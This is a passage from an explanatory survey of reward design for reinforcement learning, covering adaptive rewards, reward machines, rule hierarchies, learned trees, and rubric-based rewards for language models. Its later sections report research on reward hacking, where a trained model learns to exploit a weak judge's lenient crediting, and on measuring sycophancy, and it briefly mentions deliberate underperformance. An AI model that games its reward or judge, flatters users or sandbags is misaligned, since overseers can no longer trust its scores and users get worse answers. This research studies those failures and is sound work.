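The five-state reward stays the same throughout training, even after the agent has learned most of what it can teach. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* proposes recomputing the reward as the agent improves. In each round, a teacher looks at the agent's current policy and asks how much one learning step with a candidate reward would improve it, as measured by the base reward. For a simple learning algorithm and a teacher who considers only immediate rewards, the answer is roughly proportional to

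I(R) = Σ w(s) Σ p(a|s)² [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] [R(s, a) − R̄(s)]

The first sum runs over states and the second over actions. The weight w(s) is large for states that both the agent and the target policy visit often, and p(a|s) is the agent's current probability of taking action a in state s. A(s, a) measures how good the action is under the base reward, assuming the target policy takes over afterwards. Ā and R̄ are averages over the agent's current choices. A reward scores well if it gives more than the average amount to better-than-average actions in states with large weights.

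Suppose a candidate reward gives +1 for going right and −1 for going left in the first cell of the corridor. Without w(s), its score is 0.018 for an agent that chooses each direction half the time, but only 0.002 for an agent that goes right nine times in ten or one time in ten. The score is lower for these agents because the learning algorithm behind the formula is slow to change a nearly settled choice. So when the teacher has to use one number for a whole block of cells, it will tend to choose one that suits the cells where the agent is still undecided.

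The experiments used such limits to keep the rewards readable. In a four-room grid, nine blocks of cells and the goal each had one reward for each of four actions, for a total of 40 numbers. In a version of the key task, a small tree sorted the states into five groups by whether the agent had the key and whether it was at the key or the goal. With three actions, that makes 15 numbers. Every version of the reward also had to make each wrong action lose at least as much long-run reward as it does under the base reward.

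Agents learned faster with the changing reward than with the base reward, the 2021 method, or a reward that met the constraints without aiming to be informative. The advantage was greatest for groups of agents that started with different bad habits, such as often choosing the wrong direction at the gates. These results, too, appear only as curves. The comparison also doesn't include a changing reward free of the limits on structure, so it shows the benefit of adapting the reward but not how the blocks or the tree affect learning speed.

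A theorem in the paper also leaves open how requiring a readable reward affects learning speed. It concerns an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In each round, the teacher steers the agent away from the worst remaining action, so the agent reaches the target policy in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions. But the teacher can set the reward for every state and action freely, even if people can't read the result.

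### Reading a reward that keeps changing

In the main experiments, the teacher recomputed the reward every five episodes. The published pictures show rewards as late as episode 200,000, by which time the teacher had recomputed the reward 40,000 times. A person could read any one version in a minute or two, but could not read all 40,000. Such frequent updates seem to be unnecessary. In further runs, the teacher waited 100 or 1,000 episodes between updates, which reduced the variation in the results without affecting overall performance. With an update every 1,000 episodes, a reader would have 200 versions to look through by episode 200,000.

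The objective doesn't change during this process, and a reader can take it from the base reward. The invariance condition applies to every version. But the condition depends on the long-run value of each action, so a reader can't check it from the formula alone, as they can with potential-based shaping.

It is also harder to explain why a particular block of cells has a particular reward, because the reward depends on what the agent was doing at the time. Agents with different policies received different rewards for the same moves. The rewards that Singh and colleagues found by search were similarly hard to explain, since their values made sense only to someone who knew the learner's weaknesses. Here the weaknesses also change, so an explanation needs a record of the policy alongside each version of the reward. In an educational game, the same move could earn a pupil different rewards from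 one week to the next.

Someone following the training would also have to ignore the return the agent collects, because it might rise from a change in the reward rather than from better behaviour. The experiments avoid this problem by always plotting the base return. The paper acknowledges that changing rewards could make learning unstable and that there is little theory about when this happens.

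### Sparse tables and short formulas

The ninefold slowdown in the grid comes from rewarding fewer states. Devidze and colleagues did not test their rewards on readers, so their results don't show whether fewer rewarded states make a reward easier to read. The thesis reports experiments only with reinforcement learning agents and proposes studies with human learners, for example on surgical simulators, as future work.

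The sparser reward may not always be the more readable one. Six rewarded cells with four actions each can hold 24 different numbers, which come from the optimiser without any explanation of what they mean. The potential-based reward covers all 49 cells, but a short formula roughly describes the potential. The best return from a cell is about 10 × 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of steps to the goal cell. If a designer published this formula next to the base reward, readers would have two short rules, and agents would probably learn nearly as fast as with the exact potential. If we judge readability by the length of the description, a readable reward would slow learning very little, at least in a task where a short formula gives a good potential.

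Sparseness makes more sense when people encounter rewards one at a time and never read a formula, as pupils do in an educational game. The trade-off that Devidze and colleagues measured is most relevant to such uses.

### Knowing the answer in advance

Both methods require the teacher to know a good policy, and the long-run value of each action, before training begins. In the grid, the teacher calculated these from a complete description of the environment. The episode counts don't include that work. A designer who already has the best policy could give it to a machine agent directly instead of training it.

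This requirement is reasonable for human pupils, who can't copy a policy directly and whose teacher normally knows the solution. But none of the experiments included human pupils. For machine agents, the methods would be more useful if a rough solution were enough. Devidze and colleagues say that approximate values can replace exact ones, and the 2024 paper argues that a mediocre target policy can work if its estimates still indicate nearly optimal actions. But the target policy was optimal in the four-room and key experiments with the changing reward.

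Devidze's thesis also describes a method that needs no teacher, in which the agent designs its own rewards as it learns and gets bonuses for exploring. Nobody has to know the answer, but the method is no longer meant to produce readable rewards. In a table comparing existing techniques, Devidze marks interpretability as not applicable to rewards that agents learn for themselves.

The tasks are also small, with 49 states in the grid and 40 in the coarse version of the line. Devidze and colleagues want to avoid listing every constraint so that the method can handle larger problems, and the 2024 paper leaves continuous environments to future work. The robot experiments by Lee and colleagues are much larger, but they do not vary readability by itself, so they cannot show whether the ninefold slowdown would grow or shrink on a harder task.

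## The case for building rewards from named parts

Devidze and colleagues kept rewards readable by giving most states no reward. Another approach is to build the reward from events and rules that people can already name, such as delivering a coffee or staying clear of the walls. The reader then checks a short list of named conditions instead of interpreting a number for each state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reward Machines* that the agent could also use this structure to learn faster, and that there is little reason to hide it, since in most applications somebody has to program the reward anyway.

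### A reward that depends on what happened earlier

A reward machine is a small diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a reward and a condition on named events. A labelling function L looks at each step the agent takes, from s to s′ by action a, and returns the set of events that occurred. If the machine is in state u, two rules give its next state and the reward:

u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′))

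r = ρ(u, L(s, a, s′))

In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot uses.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use an office laid out as a grid. The agent picks up coffee by stepping on one kind of cell, delivers it by entering the office cell, and breaks a decoration if it steps on one. The task is to deliver coffee without breaking anything.

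| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |

Any other step leaves the machine in its current state and earns nothing. Suppose the agent enters the office first, then finds the coffee and comes back. Its first visit earns 0 and its second earns 1, although the agent makes the same move into the same cell both times. An ordinary reward function could not reward these visits differently unless the environment's state recorded whether the agent had coffee. The agent also observes the machine's state, so it can learn to head for the coffee before the pickup and for the office afterwards.

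Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of delivering the coffee with every decoration intact, which is a readable return in Knox's sense. Fetching the coffee earns nothing by itself, so the reward has no subgoal bonus that an agent could collect repeatedly.

A machine with one state can express any ordinary reward function. Machines with more states can express sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions, but they cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a room.

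### How the structure speeds learning

An agent that reaches the office without coffee would normally learn only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. But the reward machine also specifies the reward for the same step if the agent already had coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore give the learning algorithm a version of each experience for every machine state. The agent also learns from the visit how to reach the office, so it can go there once it finds coffee. This method still converges to the best policy when used with Q-learning.

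Their hierarchical method trains a separate policy for each arrow and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It often learns faster at first but can settle on worse behaviour, because each policy tries to complete its own arrow as soon as possible. In the office, the agent goes to the nearest coffee even when another pickup point would make the whole trip shorter.

A test with a simulated cheetah-like robot showed both effects. The robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, and each lap earned 1,000, minus small penalties for using force. When trained with the extra experiences, it averaged about nine laps because it learned to slow down before turning. The hierarchical agent ran at full speed until it reached each point, overshot, and averaged about six. A standard algorithm given only the actual experiences did no better than random after 30 million steps. On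 a second task, a single run through a chain of checkpoints, the hierarchical method did best. Both methods need more computation per step.

The machine can also supply the potential for potential-based shaping. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the best return from each machine state as if the agent could trigger any event, then use its negative as the potential. With a discount factor of 0.9, the potentials are −0.9 before the coffee and −1 after it. The table compares the resulting rewards with those from the same potential without the minus sign.

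| Step | Base reward | With their potential | With the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful, before coffee | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Picking up the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneventful, after coffee | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Breaking a decoration, before coffee | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Breaking a decoration, after coffee | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Delivering the coffee | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

Both versions preserve the best policies. But in the published version, breaking a decoration earns ten times as much as an uneventful step, and picking up the coffee earns nothing. An agent that breaks a decoration at once gets 0.9, and so does one that wanders forever at 0.09 a step, so the apparent bonus for breaking decorations has no effect on the ranking. This is hard to see from the rewards. The reversed version would be much easier to read, since progress carries no penalty, delay a small one and breakage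 a large one. Toro Icarte and colleagues chose their sign to encourage progress, and found that shaping helped in the grid tasks but not in the continuous ones.

### Safety first, then the target, then comfort

Many control tasks are hard to describe as a sequence of events because their requirements hold at the same time and sometimes conflict. In *HPRS*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) consider a car that must complete a lap without ever hitting a wall. It should preferably also stay near the centre of the track, keep between a minimum and a maximum speed, and steer gently and smoothly. The designer writes each requirement with a keyword: "ensure" for a safety rule, "achieve" or "conquer" for the target, and "encourage" for a comfort rule. The keyword also fixes the requirement's priority, so the designer sets no weights.

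Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1 in every state. A safety score S is either 0 or 1, while the target score T and the comfort scores C rise gradually as the car comes closer to meeting the requirement. For the driving task, the potential is

Ψ = S + S × T + S × T × (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅)

Because each score is multiplied by the more important scores, comfort counts for little until the car has made progress, and nothing counts after a crash. Halfway round the lap, with comfort scores that add up to 4, a safe car has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5. If it then hits the wall, the potential falls to 0 and the shaping term for that step is −3.5. The base reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise.

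Berducci and colleagues prove that the shaping preserves the best policy when there is no discounting. Taken literally, this would defeat the purpose of the shaping. The base reward gives a crashed car and a parked car the same return of zero, so if shaping did not change the ranking of policies, safety and comfort would matter only if they helped the car finish the lap.

The requirements count only because the published formula doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. Grześ showed that the potential has to be zero in the last state of an episode, but the formula makes no exception for that state. A crash therefore ends with a potential of 0, a car that never moves with 1, and a lap that meets every comfort rule at the finish with 7. Each car starts with a potential of 1, so the undiscounted returns, including the base reward, are −1, 0 and 7. The designers wanted this order, but Knox's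 indifference point, at which driving and staying parked are equally good, is (0 + 1) / (7 + 1), or one success in eight. Although the reward puts safety first, it would still favour driving for a car that crashed on four attempts out of five.

Discounting has a similar effect. The first version of the work, *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021), lists a discount factor of 0.99 for training but leaves it out of the shaping formula. This mismatch adds about a hundredth of the potential to the return at each step, so the car gets some reward for driving comfortably along the way.

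The method trained agents well in practice, regardless of the theory. The 2021 version reports how often agents met both the safety and target requirements, and compares the ranked reward with expert-written rewards and with weighted sums of the same requirements.

| Task | Ranked requirements | Expert-written reward | Equal weights | Weights that halve by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 73% | 74% | 69% | 75% |
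| Following another car | 99% | 97% | 73% | 81% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 91% | 72% | 91% | 91% |
| Walking on flat ground | 96% | 99% | 40% | 43% |
| Walking over obstacles | 85% | 29% | 3% | 3% |

The ranking was no better than a weighted sum for driving or landing, but it worked on the walking tasks, where the weighted sums failed. Adding the comfort rules raised the share of time the car drove smoothly from 32 to 70 per cent and the share it stayed below the maximum speed from 36 to 99 per cent, but lowered the share it stayed above the minimum speed from 89 to 48 per cent. The 2025 version extended the comparison to eight tasks, and the results were again comparable to those from the expert-written rewards.

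Berducci and colleagues then put the driving policies on F1TENTH cars, which are one-tenth scale and sense the walls with a laser scanner. They had trained the policies in a simulator on copies of their laboratory's tracks, randomly varying the sensor noise and motor response. One car completed a full lap on the real track, and another followed a leading car at a comfortable distance. These demonstrations show that the transfer can work, but not how reliably, because the paper reports no success rate.

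### Turning comparisons into about twenty rules

People can sometimes recognise good behaviour without being able to list the rules for it. Bewley and Lecue infer a tree of rules from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The algorithm first scores each trajectory, giving higher scores to those people usually preferred. It then spreads each score evenly over the trajectory's steps, and a leaf's reward is the average over the steps that fall in it. For example, if a leaf holds six steps from a trajectory worth 1 per step and two from a trajectory worth 0, its reward is 0.75. The algorithm grows the tree by adding the threshold that helps most, such as "distance below 5.84", then prunes rules that contribute too little.

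The even spreading is convenient, but it can reward whatever happened to accompany success. Bewley and Lecue collected preferences from 62 people on four simulated tasks. The learned rewards worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum but failed on the other two tasks. In one failure, a robot car was supposed to drive to a goal at a random position, but agents trained on the learned reward sometimes never went near it. Bewley and Lecue found the cause by reading the learned tree. It correctly rewarded being close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor and gave some reward for facing away from the goal. The car had always started facing right, so most of the successful examples had driven straight ahead.

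In another experiment, one person gave feedback while the agent was learning. In the landing task, the tree at first rewarded the agent for being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When Bewley and Lecue spread the same amount of feedback over more of the training, the new tree penalised descending too fast, and the agent landed more softly.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks. Each method received 1,000 preferences over 200 trajectories, and the experiment had ten repeats. A program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences. The table gives the median loss in performance, on a scale where 0 matches an agent trained on the true reward and 1 matches random behaviour.

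| Task | Neural network | Tree, new growth rule | Tree, original growth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase a turning aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The new rule sets each threshold by how many preferences it helps the tree predict correctly, while the original used how much rewards varied within a leaf. With the new rule, trees of about 20 leaves lost between 4 and 12 per cent in performance. This is a small loss for a reward that fits on a page, though it may be different with preferences from real people. Neither kind of model performed much worse until more than about a fifth of the comparisons had wrong answers.

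Bewley and colleagues compared the best tree for the chase, which had 17 leaves, with the true reward. The tree captured the important altitude limit of 50, and agents trained on it broke that limit in only eight of 500 flights. It missed the ideal distance of 20 to the other aircraft because its smallest distance threshold was 43.3. One leaf's reward was based on a single step from one good flight. The tree also used measurements that play no part in the true reward, although this may have helped the agent learn.

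Such a tree lets a reader trace a reward back to the comparisons behind it. The leaf for flying too low, for instance, covered 30 steps from four flights. These flights were compared 49 times with flights that visited the neighbouring leaf, and the flight that had stayed high enough was preferred every time. Without the true reward to compare against, though, a reader would need to know about flying to notice that 43.3 was too large.

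### Recovering reward code from demonstrations

A program can name its parts as functions and combine them in ways that a small tree cannot. Eureka had a language model write such programs, but it needed a success measure to choose between them. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations instead. A language model writes several Python functions that should give high rewards to states from expert behaviour and low rewards to other states. The system tests these functions, shows the model the states they score incorrectly, and has it revise them. It keeps the best programs and repeats the process. It can also train an agent on the best program and add the agent's behaviour to the examples that should score low, which exposes loopholes.

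On BabyAI, a set of grid tasks such as opening a door of a given colour, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough to find programs that perfectly separated expert states from other states, including in examples the model had not seen. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on these programs and compared them with agents trained on the true reward and with GAIL, an established method that uses a neural network to distinguish expert behaviour. GAIL received 2,000 demonstrations per task.

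| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| All tasks together | 95% | 92% | 31% |

The matching-door task shows that a program can classify recorded states perfectly and still train an agent much less well than the true reward does. In BabyAI, only the final state of each expert demonstration counted as a positive example, so a program could classify the states correctly by recognising the finished task, without guiding the agent towards it.

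When this happens, Sapora and colleagues ask the model to add shaping so that the reward rises steadily along expert trajectories. This greatly improved learning on the task with two doors. But a reward function that rises along every expert trajectory can still give more reward for a loop that no expert tried, as the approach rule does in the corridor. The instruction does not require potential-based shaping, so a reader would have to check the code for such loops.

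GRACE did less well when the state was a long list of numbers. On a simulated humanoid, agents trained on its programs scored about 5,800 to 5,900, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models reason poorly about such lists, and concede that neural networks are better suited to raw images.

### When the detectors are wrong

The main objection is that a name is only as reliable as the code that detects it. In the office grid, the agent has coffee if it has stepped on a certain cell. A real robot would need a camera and a classifier, and "coffee" in the diagram would mean whatever the classifier accepted. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) explicitly states the usual assumption that the agent can detect the events. That assumption is strong outside a simulator, and *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses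 the case where it fails.

An agent may learn to seek out the errors. Suppose the coffee detector gives a false alarm on one step in ten while the robot waits at a shelf beside the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting for a false alarm and then entering the office has an expected return of 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. A real delivery that takes n steps returns 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is lower whenever the trip takes more than eight steps. For those longer trips, the best policy is to wait at the shelf for a false alarm, even though the diagram still shows the task as "deliver the coffee". Osei's cleaning robot had a similar fault, since its sensor counted dirt under a rug as cleaned.

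Named parts make faults in a reward function easier to look for. If one part detects coffee, an engineer can test that detector alone on labelled pictures before training the agent. But average accuracy is the wrong measure, because the agent can choose where it stands and will spend its time wherever the detector's errors give it the most reward.

### When the list of parts grows

A task with a short description can also need a large reward machine. A machine that rewards delivering both coffee and mail, collected in either order, needs four states before the end, one for each combination of items the agent may have. Ten items would need 1,024. One of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tasks requires three pairs of coloured balls, each pair in a fixed order, which makes 27 combinations of progress. The instruction fits in a sentence, but the diagram would be hard to read. They note that designers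 can write tasks in other languages and have software translate them into reward machines, in which case people would read the instruction and rely on the translator.

Trees and programs that an algorithm learned from examples have no such shorter original. Bewley and colleagues limit the number of leaves in their trees, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Sapora and colleagues report that their programs increasingly reuse a library of functions as the search continues. This should help readers, but they also have to check what each function does.

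Berducci and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 rules for judging a self-driving car's behaviour, and tested their method with up to seven requirements. Each rule in a longer list would still be readable, but reading the rules one at a time might not show how the total had changed. In their driving formula, each extra comfort rule can raise the value of finishing a lap by up to 1 but does not increase the loss from a crash. With 20 comfort rules instead of five, the indifference point would fall from one success in eight to one in 23, even though safety would still be at the top of the list.

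## Written criteria as rewards for language models

Lists of rules grow even longer when the agent writes prose. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually frame text generation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. Each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word, and the only reward comes when the response ends. Developers rarely discount rewards, so the return is the score of the finished response.

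A reader therefore doesn't have to add up rewards over many steps, which was the hard part in the corridor example. The hard part here is scoring the reply. A program can check a reply to a question with a known answer, but an ordinary program cannot tell whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate, clear and kind.

### What a preference leaves out

Developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer, then train a neural network, called a reward model, to give the preferred responses higher scores. The labels record each choice but not the reason for it. Someone may have preferred a response for its accuracy, tone or length, and the network can learn to reward any feature that preferred responses tend to share.

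*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which some annotators ranking replies to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a habit often means collecting new labels. Researchers can also look for it inside the trained network, but they can avoid some of this work by writing a rubric that states in advance the reasons for preferring one reply to another.

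A person or a language model first writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight. Another language model, the judge, then reads a response and decides whether it meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The table applies these weights to an invented question about ibuprofen from a patient who takes a blood thinner.

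| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions a safer painkiller (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids telling the patient to stop the blood thinner (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The table shows where each point came from, and it also reveals a flaw in the rubric. Answer B leaves out the essential warning but gets the same reward as Answer A, because an important criterion and an optional one together weigh as much as an essential one. The label "essential" records the designer's intent, but only the weights affect training. In a longer rubric, several minor points could easily outweigh the warning.

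### Rules added to a neural reward

Mu and colleagues' method, Rule-Based Rewards, was an early form of this idea. They started from a written policy on unsafe requests and broke it into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or judgmental language. They did this because they had found that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they apply a whole policy at once. The judge estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

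R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of them. The first term comes from a neural reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated responses whose correct order they knew, such as a polite refusal above a preachy one and both above a response containing the forbidden material. They then fitted weights that reproduced this order.

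The trained model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained only for helpfulness. The method depended on a capable judge. The largest judge classified 94 per cent of the propositions correctly and the smallest 44 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The 94 per cent figure may overstate the largest judge's accuracy, since the researchers measured it on the same 518 responses they had used to tune the judge's instructions.

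The rules in this design are readable, but the reward as a whole is not, because it also includes a neural term. A reader can see how much the rules deduct for a judgmental tone, but not whether a judgmental response still scores higher than a polite one.

### A rubric for every question

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics alone, without a neural reward model. They collected about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts and had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each one, guided by a reference answer. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model, which wrote 16 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses against the rubric, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

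Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. One was the weighted sum, which a reader can check by addition. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The second method worked better overall. Compared with ratings made without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7 per cent on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. They call fixed weighted sums more interpretable but potentially brittle, and leave the choice to practitioners.

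In a further experiment on HealthBench, models trained with rubrics scored higher when the rubric writer had seen a reference answer (35.9 per cent) than when it had not (32.0 per cent). Training with rubrics written by people gave 34.8 per cent, and training with ratings made without a rubric or a reference answer gave 23.9 per cent.

Rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer, because a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining answer-checking for closed questions with rubrics for open ones beat using either type of reward alone.

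In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, a separate rubric for each prompt worked better than one short list of general criteria applied to every prompt. But separate rubrics make the full reward function too long for anyone to read, because at least seven criteria for each of 40,000 prompts add up to at least 280,000. People can still read the rubric for any one question.

### From a constitution to 329 criteria

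In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built one detailed rubric for all prompts. They started with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. Such documents state principles but leave open how much each should count when they conflict. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the text into sections and turned each section into criteria. Each criterion has a definition, a scoring scale, the source passage and notes for the judge. One criterion measures how far a response wavers when a user offers a clever argument for crossing an absolute limit. A response scores 0 for holding firm, 1 for concessions such as "just this once", and 2 for crossing the line or coming close.

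Gaebler and colleagues set four requirements for the rubric, including coverage and coherence. Coverage means including a wide range of behaviours, even those nobody plans to adjust, since training might otherwise shift them unnoticed. Coherence means that each criterion measures one behaviour. An early criterion for political balance did not meet this requirement, because a response that argued both sides well could get the same score as one that argued neither. The researchers replaced it with separate scores for liberal and conservative argument.

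Monotonicity means that a higher score always indicates more of the same thing, so raising a weight has a clear meaning. For example, feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so the rubric has a separate criterion for each fault. Judgeability means that the judge can score a criterion from the information it has. The researchers dropped deliberate underperformance as a criterion because detecting it in a single response requires knowing what the model is capable of.

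Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was hard to judge for a similar reason, since praise for a poem may be sincere. The judge therefore gets a new response to the same request without the user's opinion, and scores how far the assessment in the original response moved towards that opinion. The criterion for discrimination uses the same method but removes demographic details instead.

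The final rubric had 329 criteria, about 60 per cent of them on avoiding harm or being helpful. Many never came up in the planned experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues used only 89. They kept each criterion whose scores varied enough to distinguish responses, and every criterion they intended to adjust.

They then needed weights. They worked with three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a set of responses on the 89 criteria. With the full constitution in front of it, the model also picked the best response to each prompt, then the best of the rest, and so on until it had ranked them all. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, and the researchers chose the weights that made these rankings most probable under the formula

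P(y is picked) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z))

where r is the reward and the sum covers the responses still available. The weights therefore describe what each model appeared to value when it applied the constitution, which isn't necessarily what Anthropic intended.

### What happened when the weights changed

The main experiments tested whether changing a weight changes behaviour in the expected way. For politics, Gaebler and colleagues added a term to the fitted reward:

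r′ = r + ½βσ (conservative argument − liberal argument)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the original rewards, and β sets the strength and direction of the change. With β = 1, a response that scores two points higher for conservative than for liberal argument has its reward raised by one standard deviation. As β rose, all three trained models gave more conservative answers, even on seven groups of topics excluded from training, such as abortion and guns. Gemma and Qwen matched or exceeded both the most liberal and the most conservative existing models in the comparison.

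To make the models more helpful, the researchers raised the weights on four criteria, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult, and left the harm criteria unchanged. The models became more helpful but also more harmful. The increase in harm is unsurprising because the prompts came from a dataset of risky requests, and the researchers had kept only cases where the more helpful response was the less safe one. But someone who read only the list of changed weights would have seen no increase in the reward for harm.

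The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weight had little effect on harm, but raising the helpfulness weight made some models more liberal, especially the most conservative versions of Gemma. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following changed little across weights, although some trained models scored below the originals.

The sycophancy results are the best argument for readable weights. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so the reward increased with sycophancy. Qwen's weight was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. Gaebler and colleagues could see the mistake in Gemma's reward and correct it before training. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty greatly reduced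 the difference between the two ratings in all three models, but didn't remove it. The penalty also worked for written arguments, although the training examples were poems and mathematical solutions.

In the gender experiment, a model chose between two jobs for a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers corrupted a growing share of the preference labels until every label favoured the stereotypical choice. Neural reward models passed this bias on to the models trained with them, and the bias carried over to film recommendations. The rubric reward passed on very little of it. Its discrimination criterion records whether a person's gender changed the answer but not which gender benefited, so no weight on that criterion can favour the stereotype.

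The comparison was not quite equal. The neural reward models were trained on 400 job preferences, any of which could have been corrupted. The researchers fitted the rubric weights to 200 of these preferences and hundreds of uncorrupted rankings from the other experiments, which may have diluted the bias. The protection also has a drawback, since the reward cannot learn any preference missing from its criteria, whether biased or legitimate.

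### Choosing from a short list

These experiments all used the reward to select the best of a fixed set of responses to each prompt, then trained the model to imitate that response with supervised fine-tuning. None of them used sustained reinforcement learning. The sets of responses were small, with two for a job recommendation, five for feedback on a text and nine for a political question.

This limits what can go wrong, because a response that fools the judge can win only if it is already on the list. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model keeps writing new responses and training reinforces whatever scores well, so the model has thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how their reward would behave under those conditions.

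### When the judge gives credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) applied that pressure by training a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in some runs, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged them in others. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but had no influence on training.

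Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what they call the exploitation rate, the weighted share of criteria the training judge had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected. If the judge began to credit 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejected 39 of them, the rate would be 39 per cent.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medical / science) | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
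|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

The rise under the weaker judge is more informative than the starting rates, which are high partly because a judge's random mistakes are concentrated among new credits. The rise was about as large when Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions.

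On HealthBench, which served as a separate check, the medical model trained with the weaker judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316. Even with the weaker judge, whose reward was exploited, the model finished above its starting score.

The judges made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, for example by listing two symptoms when the rubric required three. They credited claims that a response implied but never stated. They accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the specific fact. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

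Some apparent mistakes by the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may be ordinary disagreements. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them less, which supports the main finding about weak judges.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

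Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for a problem that a better judge would not fix. They asked the panel to compare the original model with the medical model trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it had the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4 per cent without it. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest a reason for the reversal.

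| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

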